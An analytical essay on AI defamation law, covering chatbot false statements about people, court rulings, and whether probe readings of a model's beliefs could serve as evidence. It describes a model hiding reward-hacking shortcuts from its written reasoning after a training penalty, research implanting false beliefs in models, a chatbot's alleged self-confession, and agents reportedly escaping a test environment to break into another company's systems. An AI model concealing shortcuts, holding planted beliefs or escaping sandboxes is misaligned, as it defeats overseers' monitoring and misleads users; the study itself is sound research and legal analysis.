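Keene may have a better argument on this point. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI lawsuits, describes the complaint he filed in October. He originally sued over several statements, including one that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that Google apologised, blaming an error by its AI. He now alleges that an AI Overview repeated the Butner claim in June 2026. If so, somebody at Google had known for about a year that the claim was false. Keene would still have to show that the person who apologised was responsible for the summaries, or told someone who was. The October filing also adds newer statements, such as one calling him a "successful drug/gun dealer", that his 2025 complaints to Google could not have covered.

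Adams also gave some weight to Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI invented its sources, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That inference is weaker when a model does the fabricating. A reporter who makes up a source is also the person whose knowledge counts, but in Starbuck's case the knowledge that counts belongs to Google's staff, who may never have seen the sources the model allegedly invented. The fabrication shows that the staff were reckless only if they knew about it, and Starbuck can use his letters to argue that they knew, without inferring it from the fabrication.

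### The chatbot's confession

The oddest evidence in *Starbuck* comes from the chatbot. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically.

Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a source he himself accused of constantly lying about him. It also suggested that he had obtained the answers through manipulative questioning. Adams declined to disregard the answers because it was possible that the AI could examine its own design, had learned that Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and had accurately reported this. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

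Google's objection is not quite logically sound, because an unreliable witness sometimes tells the truth, and Starbuck can consistently believe one answer and reject 22 others. But he needs a reason to believe that one. People's confessions are persuasive because confessing usually harms them, whereas a chatbot loses nothing by confessing and may just be agreeing with a user who suggested the answer. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, a user who claimed expertise could get a model to change its answer.

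The content of the confessions is also a problem, because a model keeps no count of its conversations with other people. It could accurately report the figure of 2,843,917 only if Google's software had given it usage records, and an exact seven-digit number is the kind of detail a model might make up. The confession of bias is a little more credible, because researchers have trained models to describe habits that earlier training gave them. But even if a model could correctly report that it was biased against conservatives, that ability would not let it identify the cause. The bias might have come from the training text, and the model's activations do not store the executives' motives.

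Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively on libel by AI, notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* that actual malice means the company's knowledge or recklessness, not the AI's. He calls the AI's confessions red herrings because, in his view, what a company's AI tells users about the facts or the law is not an admission by the company, or even evidence. He takes Starbuck's other allegations more seriously, especially that Google kept publishing the claims after its executives and lawyers knew they were false.

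Volokh is surely right about these confessions. If Google engineered a bias, its emails and its instructions to the people who rated the model's answers would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

### Courts that do not ask

The Munich Regional Court held Google liable without examining what anyone knew. Two publishing companies complained that AI Overviews had linked them to scams. According to the English text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026), the summaries accused one of them of luring customers into "subscription traps", demanding money that people had already paid, and changing its name to avoid identification. The court ordered Google to stop in May 2026.

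German law distinguishes direct from indirect responsibility for an unlawful statement. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible. Under that approach a search engine's knowledge matters, because it generally has to act only once someone has told it about a clear violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews. According to the headnotes of the ruling (LG München I), AI Overviews are Google's own content rather than mere search results, and Google cannot rely on the protections that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's material.

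According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that AI Overviews are in Google's own words and contain claims that appear in none of the sources. The court also thought that treating them as search results would leave people harmed by machine-made falsehoods without a remedy. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google has contested the ruling.

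As in *Hulton v. Jones*, an honest mistake is no defense. But the publishers were asking for an order about the future, not for damages, and it makes sense to stop a false statement whether or not anyone believed it. To award damages, a German court would normally have to find intent or negligence, and would then face some of the same questions as Judge Cason.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded a customer about C$650 in damages for a chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could book a flight at full price and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not allow claims after travel. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held Air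 Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Air Canada's chatbot misstated a policy that another page of the airline's website stated correctly. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the airline therefore "knew" that the chatbot's statement was false. If Moffatt had alleged fraud, the tribunal would have had to decide that, and he would probably have lost unless someone at the airline knew what the chatbot was telling people.

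### The programmer's knowledge

The Singapore Court of Appeal had to answer this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), because the case depended on what one side knew when two computer programs made a contract. B2C2 used a computer program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the normal supply of prices. B2C2's program then used a fallback price set by its programmer and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

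Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made an obvious mistake about the price, and that B2C2 knew this and could not hold them to the trades. But no human at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. He had chosen an extreme price as a precaution, without knowing that anyone would accept it by mistake, so the trades stood. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought of those trades, and any such trader would have recognised a serious error at once.

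The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed instructions, because its programmer's plans explain what it does. The developers of a language model do not plan its sentences in this way. The people who built the landlord's chatbot would know nothing about the applicant's record, so if a court examined their knowledge, a claim for deceit would fail almost automatically. The trial judge in *Quoine* suggested that courts might have to reconsider this approach for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

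The Singapore test would cover a developer who deliberately built a model to defame certain people, because the developer would have had that intention before the model wrote anything. Starbuck's allegation of engineered bias would meet the test if he could prove it. The test would also cover staff who learned that the program kept making a false claim and left it running, because it includes what they know up to the time the program acts.

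### From the model to the company

Even if a probe showed beyond reasonable doubt that the landlord's chatbot internally represented the claim about the applicant's conviction as false, the applicant would still have to prove what a responsible person at the company thought under the rule in *Starbuck*, because a model's activations are not a person's state of mind.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Articles in the newspaper's own files contradicted parts of an advertisement, but nobody had checked them before printing it. The Court held that the presence of those articles did not mean the Times knew the advertisement was false. A model's activations seem similar to those files. The company has them and could check them, but the landlord will already have read the answer before anyone thinks to do so.

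James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, has suggested a way past this obstacle. He points out that courts already attribute knowledge to corporations, which have no brains. So a model's lack of a human mind cannot settle whether its internal state could count as knowledge. Some courts have found that a corporation knew things no individual knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew about a customer's cash withdrawals and treat the total as the bank's knowledge.

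Grimmelmann's point defeats the objection that only a human being can know anything, but it is not enough for a claimant to succeed. Courts usually build a corporation's knowledge out of what its people know, and each of the bank's employees knew something, whereas a model's activations might contain information that no employee ever had. Judges have also been reluctant to combine different people's knowledge in fraud claims. In the English case of *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), a bungalow's owner knew about its defects, but the estate agent who praised it to the buyers did not. The owner was not liable for fraud, because neither man had been dishonest and the court would not combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's words. An English court therefore seems unlikely to combine a probe reading with a company's words.

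If a model's internal state counted as the company's belief, it would also have to count when it favoured the company, which claimants would dislike. A developer accused of fraud over the applicant's conviction could produce a reading showing that the model scored the claim as true, and plead an honest belief that none of its staff had ever held. This defence would be stronger for models that were worse at detecting their own fabrications.

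### When the staff see the number

The other way around the obstacle relies on an employee's doubt, so the model need not know anything. Suppose the company's software records the model's internal confidence in each claim, and an employee sees a low figure beside the claim about the applicant but leaves the claim unchanged. A court could treat the figure like any other warning that an editor read and ignored, such as a note from a fact-checker.

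What the record proves would depend on who saw it and how much it told them.

| What the company's staff saw | What a claimant could argue |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although the software stored a low figure | The company had the information but did not know it, as with the newspaper's files |
| A report that the model is often unsure about private people | The company knew of a risk; like OpenAI's warnings, this says little about one statement |
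| An alert about this statement, before or while users could see it | The employee may have had serious doubts, if she understood the figure |
| The same alert, after a complaint from the person accused | The employee had two separate reasons to doubt the statement |

In the third row, the employee has to know what the number means, and an engineer familiar with Cacioli's model would have read "5%" as something closer to 22%. The number also has to be low enough. AEI reports that Cason required awareness that the specific output was probably false. If a model was right about private people 54% of the time and had a calibrated confidence of 0.54 in each claim, its developer would not have that awareness, because each claim would be slightly more likely to be true than false. The test in *St. Amant* is serious doubts, which might cover a claim with nearly even odds, but a defendant would contest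 that reading.

Scale is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and the software marks 1% of them as doubtful. If checking each marked answer took a minute, the company would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days. In practice staff would see averages, and the claimant would be in the second row with Walters. The landlord's chatbot also answered in seconds, so an employee who saw an alert that afternoon could not have doubted the statement when the chatbot made it.

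Logged confidence would therefore be most useful in a case about a statement that a chatbot keeps repeating, as Keene says Google's did. A complaint by itself provides much of the evidence that the company knew the statement was false, because it identifies the statement and explains what is wrong with it. But companies receive many complaints from people who dislike true statements about themselves, so an employee could honestly disbelieve one. If she checked the model's internal confidence and found it very low, it would be much harder to believe that she had doubted the complaint. If she found it high, the company would have some evidence that she left the statement up in good faith.

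The applicant for the flat has no such history with the chatbot. It answered one landlord once, and the applicant may not learn what it told her until long afterwards. Because he is a private person, he can sue for negligence without proving that anyone knew the statement was false. For that claim, the report in the second row may help him more than any reading from the conversation, because it would show that the developer knew its model was unreliable about people like him. Under *Walters* he would still need to show what a careful developer would have done about it.

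## Would a reading of a model's belief be good enough as evidence?

Even if a court decided that a model's internal state mattered, one side would still have to persuade a judge to admit a reading of that state, and then persuade a jury that it proved something. For a century, American courts have mostly excluded lie detector results.

### Blood pressure, polygraphs and brain scans

James Frye, accused of murder in Washington, D.C., wanted his jury to hear from a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court upheld the refusal because an expert could rely in court only on a scientific method that was generally accepted in its field.

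Some states still use that test. Federal judges now use a broader one from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* lists the main factors a judge considers: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

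The polygraph, which records signs of stress such as sweating and changes in breathing, has done badly under both tests. Edward Scheffer, an airman, failed a drug test but passed a polygraph in which he denied using drugs. He argued that a military rule banning all polygraph evidence violated his right to defend himself. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Scheffer* (Thomas, 1998), citing laboratory work that put the polygraph's accuracy at about 87% and field studies in which it did little better than chance. Justice Thomas also worried that polygraphs would intrude on the jury's job of deciding whom to believe, but only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. No general federal ban applies outside the military, and some federal appeals courts let the trial judge decide whether to admit polygraph evidence.

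In the closest precedent, prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, who ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, of defrauding Medicare. According to ABA Journal's *In Case of First Impression, 6th Circuit Nixes Lie-Detecting MRI*, he offered a brain scan to show that he was telling the truth when he said he had billed in good faith. His expert, Steven Laken, had patented the method. Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau* reports that Laken put its accuracy at 86% to 97%, based on laboratory studies.

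One of Semrau's first two scans classified him as deceptive. Laken blamed fatigue and scanned him again, and the result was favourable. Laken also reported that when someone claimed to be truthful, a "deceptive" result was right only 6% of the time.

In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Stranch (2012) upheld the trial court's decision to exclude the scans. *the new lie detector test* (2012), a post on a blog about the court's decisions, explains that even the favourable research showed too high an error rate, and that a supporter of the technology had acknowledged that it is hard to know the truth in real cases. Laken also couldn't say whether any particular answer was truthful, only that Semrau's answers were truthful overall. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, reports that a month earlier a Maryland judge had excluded a similar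 scan from a murder trial under the *Frye* test.

Neither decision was meant to be permanent. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reproduces a passage in which the *Semrau* court accepted that "some advancing technology" might eventually be good enough.

### Which objections apply to a model

In brain-scan studies of lying, researchers typically told volunteers to lie, and a volunteer following instructions may differ from a man facing prison. Almost the same objection applies to lie detectors for models, which researchers test in much the same way. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on the activations of four open models that had been instructed to lie in some of their answers. With the most data and the fullest access, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie.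 On other kinds of lie, the average was 0.67. On one of these, in which models changed an answer because of a harmful request, the probes for two models did no better than chance.

More training data often made the probes' results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were partly detecting the instruction to lie. Nobody instructed the landlord's chatbot to lie about the applicant, so an expert who quoted the 0.99 to a jury would repeat Laken's mistake.

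Semrau's complaint about overall results also applies to the many detectors that average a model's activations over a whole answer. If the chatbot's answer mentioned the applicant's age, employer and conviction, a high score would not show which of the three it had lied about.

Other objections are much weaker for a model. A scanner measures blood flow, which is only a rough guide to what brain cells are doing, while an engineer can record every number in a model's activations. A model doesn't get tired or nervous. An expert can also test the model that made the statement on thousands of other questions, whereas Laken had to rely on studies of other people's brains. This would give a court an error rate for that particular speaker, which it has never had with a human witness.

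That advantage depends on having lies and honest errors to test with, and researchers have trouble proving which is which. Exact measurement also does little to prevent mistakes in interpretation, because most errors occur when a probe is used to interpret the numbers.

### The federal rule that stalled

An expert would normally present a probe reading in court, and Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires her to show that her method is reliable. There is a gap when no expert testifies. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

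The federal judiciary responded by proposing Rule 707, which is unrelated to the military polygraph ban of the same number. The first version would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the Rule 702 standards. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the public comment period as August 2025 to February 2026.

According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether courts needed a rule yet. In May 2026 the committee, which Judge Furman chairs, redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert after all, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof of reliability. The committee then decided not to publish the redraft,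 and to consult technical experts first.

The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether proposed FRE 707 is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, so the rule may never take effect.

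The committee's draft note is still the best guide to what a careful judge might want to know. Under the note, a judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps, whether someone could reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although an expert could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate.

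A truth probe trained on statements about cities and arithmetic would have difficulty meeting the first of these when the disputed claim is about a private man's criminal record. It is less clear how the draft would treat a chatbot's confession, like the one Starbuck alleges, because the draft covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and people don't need to be experts to describe their own beliefs.

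### How much a positive reading proves

Evidence is relevant in an American court if it makes a disputed fact even slightly more likely. A judge might therefore admit a reading from a weak detector even though it proves very little. How much it proves depends on how common lies are among the statements people sue over.

Suppose that 5% of disputed false statements by chatbots are lies and the rest are honest errors, and that a detector correctly classifies 82% of each. Of 1,000 disputed statements, 50 are lies, and the detector flags 41 of them. The other 950 are honest errors, and it wrongly flags 171 of those. So 41 of the 212 flagged statements, or about 19%, are lies. At 65% accuracy, only 9% of flagged statements would be lies.

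The 5% is made up, because nobody knows the real figure. The accuracy figures are the two best scores Cooney and colleagues reported on models trained to lie. These are balanced accuracies, so treating a detector as equally good on lies and honest errors is a further assumption.

The likelihood ratio makes it easier to see what a detector contributes. It is the share of lies the detector flags divided by the share of honest errors it flags:

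odds of a lie after the reading = odds before × (share of lies flagged / share of honest errors flagged)

At 82% accuracy, the likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The odds of a lie before the reading are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose a public figure has to show the court at least a 75% chance of a lie. The 75% is also illustrative, since courts have not agreed on a number for "clear and convincing" proof. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, so the detector would need a likelihood ratio of 3 × 19 = 57. A detector equally accurate on lies and honest errors would have to be right more than 98% of the time to reach that ratio. Even to meet the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, it would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

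A claimant could do better with a detector that rarely raises false alarms, even if it misses most lies. One that flags 31% of lies and 1% of honest errors also has an average accuracy of 65%, but its likelihood ratio is 31. The table shows how a positive reading changes the chance of a lie.

| Chance of a lie before the reading | Right 65% of the time on both | Right 82% of the time on both | Flags 31% of lies and 1% of honest errors |
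|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 19% | 62% |
| 20% | 32% | 53% | 89% |
| 40% | 55% | 75% | 95% |

The last column looks promising, but its figures depend heavily on the 1% rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 3%, the 62% in the top row would fall to about 35%. Testers would need many honest errors to tell those two rates apart, and Cooney and colleagues included few.

Other evidence can change the result by changing the probability of a lie before the detector's reading is considered. Suppose the company that runs the chatbot had instructed it to discourage landlords from accepting certain tenants, and that 40% of false statements made under such instructions are lies. A positive reading from the 82% detector would then raise the probability of a lie to 75%, which meets the illustrative standard. But the instruction, with a likelihood ratio of almost 13, would have raised the odds of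 a lie more than the detector did. It would also be evidence of what people at the company intended.

Two probes that read the same activations will often make the same mistakes, so a second positive reading adds less evidence than an independent one would. In the worst case it adds none, and the chance of a lie stays at 19%, as it was after the first reading. If two 82% detectors made their mistakes independently, positive readings from both would raise the chance from 5% to about 52%.

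Developers could rely more on a negative reading from the 82% detector, which lowers the chance of a lie from 5% to about 1%. But the result is low mostly because the chance was only 5% to begin with. The example also leaves out statements on which the model had no view, which are fraudulent under *Derry v Peek*.

### Who gets to look inside

The developer usually holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it processes its input. Without them, an outside expert cannot read the activations. An applicant suing over the conviction might have only the text the landlord saw on screen.

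Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internals helps detect lies. They gave their probes the text of the model's replies, then added a summary of the output probabilities, then the activations one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output. Adding that first layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less.

More training data only partly made up for the lack of access to a model's activations. Probes without this access reached an AUROC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts, slightly below the 0.92 reached by probes given one layer of activations and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, probes reached 0.98. The need for access also varied by model. Probes using only the text reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a Mistral model.

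These results suggest that, as a compromise, a judge could order the developer to provide activations from a single layer and let it keep the rest of the model secret. A company would accept that much more readily than handing over the weights. But the figures are for the kinds of lies the probes were trained on. On unfamiliar lies, extra access helped less reliably, and for one kind it made the probes slightly worse.

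Companies resist giving outsiders access because of trade secrets and users' privacy. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from the evaluation group METR investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Unlike invited researchers, a court can compel a company to produce evidence, but it would still have to decide how much secrecy to allow.

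### Replaying the conversation

To use a probe, an expert can feed the recorded conversation back through the model and read the activations at each token, which is how Goyal and colleagues got theirs. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the landlord might get a different answer if she asked the same question again. But the transcript already contains the results of those random choices, so the activations should come out the same each time, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

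To do this she needs the exact version of the model and all the text it processed, including the system prompt, any search results and any hidden chain of thought. The landlord's screenshot shows none of these three. Courts can order companies to keep some of this material. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes an order requiring OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT user logs, including those users had deleted.

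The logs are not enough if the model that made the accusation is no longer available. Developers regularly replace the model behind a chatbot, sometimes without changing its name, and the applicant may not hear about the accusation for a year. An expert could test the newer version instead, but its confidence in the accusation may differ from the older model's.

Asking the model the question afresh several times can still help show whether it had a settled view. But the expert would have to reproduce the landlord's conversation closely, since earlier messages can change both a model's answers and a probe's readings. If she gave the model only the sentence "He has a 2019 conviction for fraud", she would be measuring its response to a different text.

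### Choosing the probe

Even with the right model and the full transcript, two competent experts could get opposite readings if they trained their probes on different statements, read different layers or set different thresholds. Readings can also differ by chance. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of access, data and probe size 64 times with different random starting points and samples, and some of their charts show only the best run. Showing the best run is reasonable when measuring what an auditor could achieve, but an expert in a lawsuit could use the same freedom to choose the reading her client wants.

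Suppose the chatbot made an honest error, and the claimant's expert tries five probes that each wrongly flag 18% of honest errors. If the probes' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags the statement is 63%. Probes trained on similar data would share some mistakes, which lowers that figure, but a jury shown only the positive reading would still be badly misled.

The developer has a greater opportunity to select a favourable reading, because it can run as many probes as it likes in private and take only the best result to court. Semrau had a similar advantage because the prosecutors didn't know about his scans until he had taken them, so an unfavourable result would not have hurt his case. The appeals court counted this against him. A judge could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to agree on the probe, layer, threshold and text before anyone runs the conversation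 through the model, and to disclose every reading they take.

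## Would the measure stay valid if liability depended on it?

Agreeing on a probe in advance would limit cherry-picking within one lawsuit. It would do less to constrain a company that had known for years how courts would measure its models, because the company could prepare its models, tests and records long before the landlord asked her question.

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, exam results are a fair guide to a school's teaching until its funding depends on them and teachers start drilling pupils on old papers.

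A law might excuse a company for its chatbot's false statement if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and a lie detector found no sign of lying. The company could then try to improve these readings without making the model more reliable. It could also make the model actually confident in false claims. A better instrument would help against misleading readings, but it wouldn't help against real confidence in false claims, because it would measure that confidence correctly.

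### Picking the test

The easiest way for a company to improve its results without changing the model is to choose the test questions. If a model is right about famous people 94% of the time and about private people 54% of the time, the company can report 94% by testing it only on famous people. The company can also try several sets of questions and report the best result. If a model is right 80% of the time and the company tries ten sets of 100 questions, the best set will, by chance, show about 86% on average.

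Validity also depends on which calibration measure is used. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) calls a measure truthful if it gives a forecaster who knows the real chances an incentive to report them. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) showed in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that the established calibration measures do not meet this definition.

Suppose a model makes ten claims that each have a 0.9 chance of being right and ten that each have a 0.5 chance, and it reports those probabilities as its confidence. By luck, all ten of the likelier claims turn out right, and four of the others do. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in each group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. If the model had reported 0.7 for every claim, the ECE would have been zero, because 14 of the 20 claims were right.

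Hartline and colleagues proved that, on the calibration measures they examined, replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. They give the example of a doctor who would have reason to misreport her estimate of a tumour's risk to look well calibrated. Their own measure splits the forecasts at a random threshold between 0 and 1, squares the total error on each side, and averages the result over all thresholds. No forecaster can expect to score better on this measure by misreporting. A legislature could therefore close that loophole by adopting the measure, but would still have to decide which claims the company must test.

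Companies also control what they publish and when. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager".

### Not looking

A company might prefer not to measure the model's confidence at all, because an alert on an employee's screen could help prove that she had serious doubts. The company can avoid creating that evidence by never building the alert software.

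Courts have dealt with deliberate ignorance before. In *St. Amant*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that its test might reward ignorance, but it limited that reward in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989). An Ohio newspaper had printed damaging accusations against a candidate for judge. Its staff never interviewed a key witness or listened to a recording the candidate had given them. The Court held that a failure to investigate does not prove actual malice by itself, but that purposely avoiding the truth can support such a finding. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

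The developer of the landlord's chatbot might escape liability under both decisions. The newspaper avoided the truth about one candidate, whereas a developer that decides not to record confidence avoids information about millions of statements its model has yet to make. Nobody at the developer believes that the model will probably invent a conviction for this particular applicant. The argument for liability is stronger after a complaint. An employee who has a tool that could check the model's confidence in a specific accusation, and declines to use it, looks more like the newspaper's staff.

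A simpler remedy is to change the burden of proof. If the company had to prove that its model was confident, as a seller must prove reasonable belief under the Misrepresentation Act, a company without a reading would have no defence. Companies would still have a reason to measure privately and keep only the helpful results, so the rule would also have to require them to keep all results.

Companies could also design a system to avoid a damaging reading. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, point out that a developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make it very hard to interpret. They also imagine a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. A network of AI systems could work similarly, with no identifiable part stating anything it disbelieves. Putting the burden of proof on the company would deal with the uninterpretable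 system, but it would help less with the network, because the part that makes the statements might pass every test.

### Hedging everything

If a company were liable only for falsehoods that its model stated confidently, it could train the model never to sound confident. The chatbot would tell the landlord that the applicant "may have" a conviction, and it would hedge even on well-established facts, such as the capital of France. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) likewise found that a forecaster can sometimes get a better score on U-calibration, a measure meant to protect people who act on forecasts, by exaggerating her uncertainty.

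Hedging does little for the applicant, because a landlord with five other candidates can reject him over a claim worded as "may have". Hedging every claim is at least easy to spot, and customers would soon tire of it.

A company is more likely to hedge selectively, on the subjects that lead to lawsuits. This isn't always bad. A chatbot that declined to discuss private people's criminal records without a source would behave much as a careful letting agent should. But declining to answer is very different from repeating an accusation with "may" added, and a rule based only on confidence might treat the two alike.

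### Making the model believe it

Evans and colleagues identify a deeper problem with rules that check only whether a system is honest, meaning that it states only what it believes. A chatbot that sells roof repairs, for example, might sell more of them when it tells homeowners their roofs are unsafe. Suppose its training rewards sales and penalises statements that contradict its beliefs. If the model comes to believe the roofs are unsafe, it can make the sales and still pass the honesty check. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion.

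Training might give a system a false belief without anyone intending it. A developer might also induce the belief on purpose, then use the system where the belief misleads customers most and interferes least with the system's performance. If beliefs could be changed temporarily, a developer could switch one on whenever a falsehood was useful, and a system might even do this to itself.

Evans and colleagues made this argument without an experiment, but later work shows that developers can change what a model appears to take as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* to develop tools for safety research. For each of 24 false claims, they separately trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents written as though the claim were true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models used the claims in practical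 tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them when another model argued against them. On most kinds of claim, an ordinary truth probe tended to score the false version as true and the real fact as false.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when the probe caught a falsehood, it may have detected quirks of the artificial documents rather than disbelief in the model. Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were much more fragile. A false claim that an obscure man was convicted of a crime is closer to the plausible claims, since the model probably has no information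 that contradicts it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to letting a developer switch a model's beliefs on. They trained a small model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as true. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the model used the claim as its own knowledge at a rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 other claims, and 0.86 after 10,000. They also found that the model's activations pointed no more towards words such as "false" and "wrong" for the false claims than for true ones.

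The beliefs switched on by a prompt were shallower than those implanted by separate training, and the model often abandoned them when a user pushed back. It was also more likely to mention the prompt as its source when a claim concerned recent events, because it had no other knowledge of them. An invented report of a recent criminal conviction might therefore be easier to trace to the prompt than a false claim about science.

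A company that planted a false belief in a model would be taking a large legal risk. The training documents would be in its files, and the staff who commissioned them would know that the claim was false. Under *Derry v Peek*, their knowledge would make it ordinary fraud, whatever the model believed. An accidental delusion is harder to deal with because it can arise without anyone at the company knowing. The experiments show that a model can become deluded, but not how often commercial training would cause this.

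The objective part of reasonable belief offers some protection. The roof-repair chatbot may be sincere, but an inspector could compare its statements with the condition of the roofs and find that it had poor grounds for them. Evans and colleagues prefer to judge a system by whether it should have recognised that a statement was too likely to be false, regardless of what it believed.

### A penalty in the wrong place

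Google measured what happened when a training penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning, where the model was admitting to misconduct (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

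If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both figures for unmentioned shortcuts come from one small run that was not part of any production model, so other models may respond more or less strongly.

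When developers train a model against a detector, the detector can stop tracking what it was built to detect. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, added a training stage that penalised the model for mentioning that a claim came from the prompt, and warned that this made their own measure of belief harder to trust.

Google's percentages describe written reasoning, not activations, so they can't be applied to truth probes. But Google produced this result without trying to hide anything. If courts treated a written doubt as proof of actual malice, a company might train its model to avoid legally risky language, and its transcripts might then contain fewer doubts but just as many false accusations.

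### Rewarding honest confidence

One defence is to score confidence in a way that makes exaggeration costly. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her real estimate. The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, has this property. If a claim has a chance *q* of being right and the model states a confidence *c*, the expected penalty is

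*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

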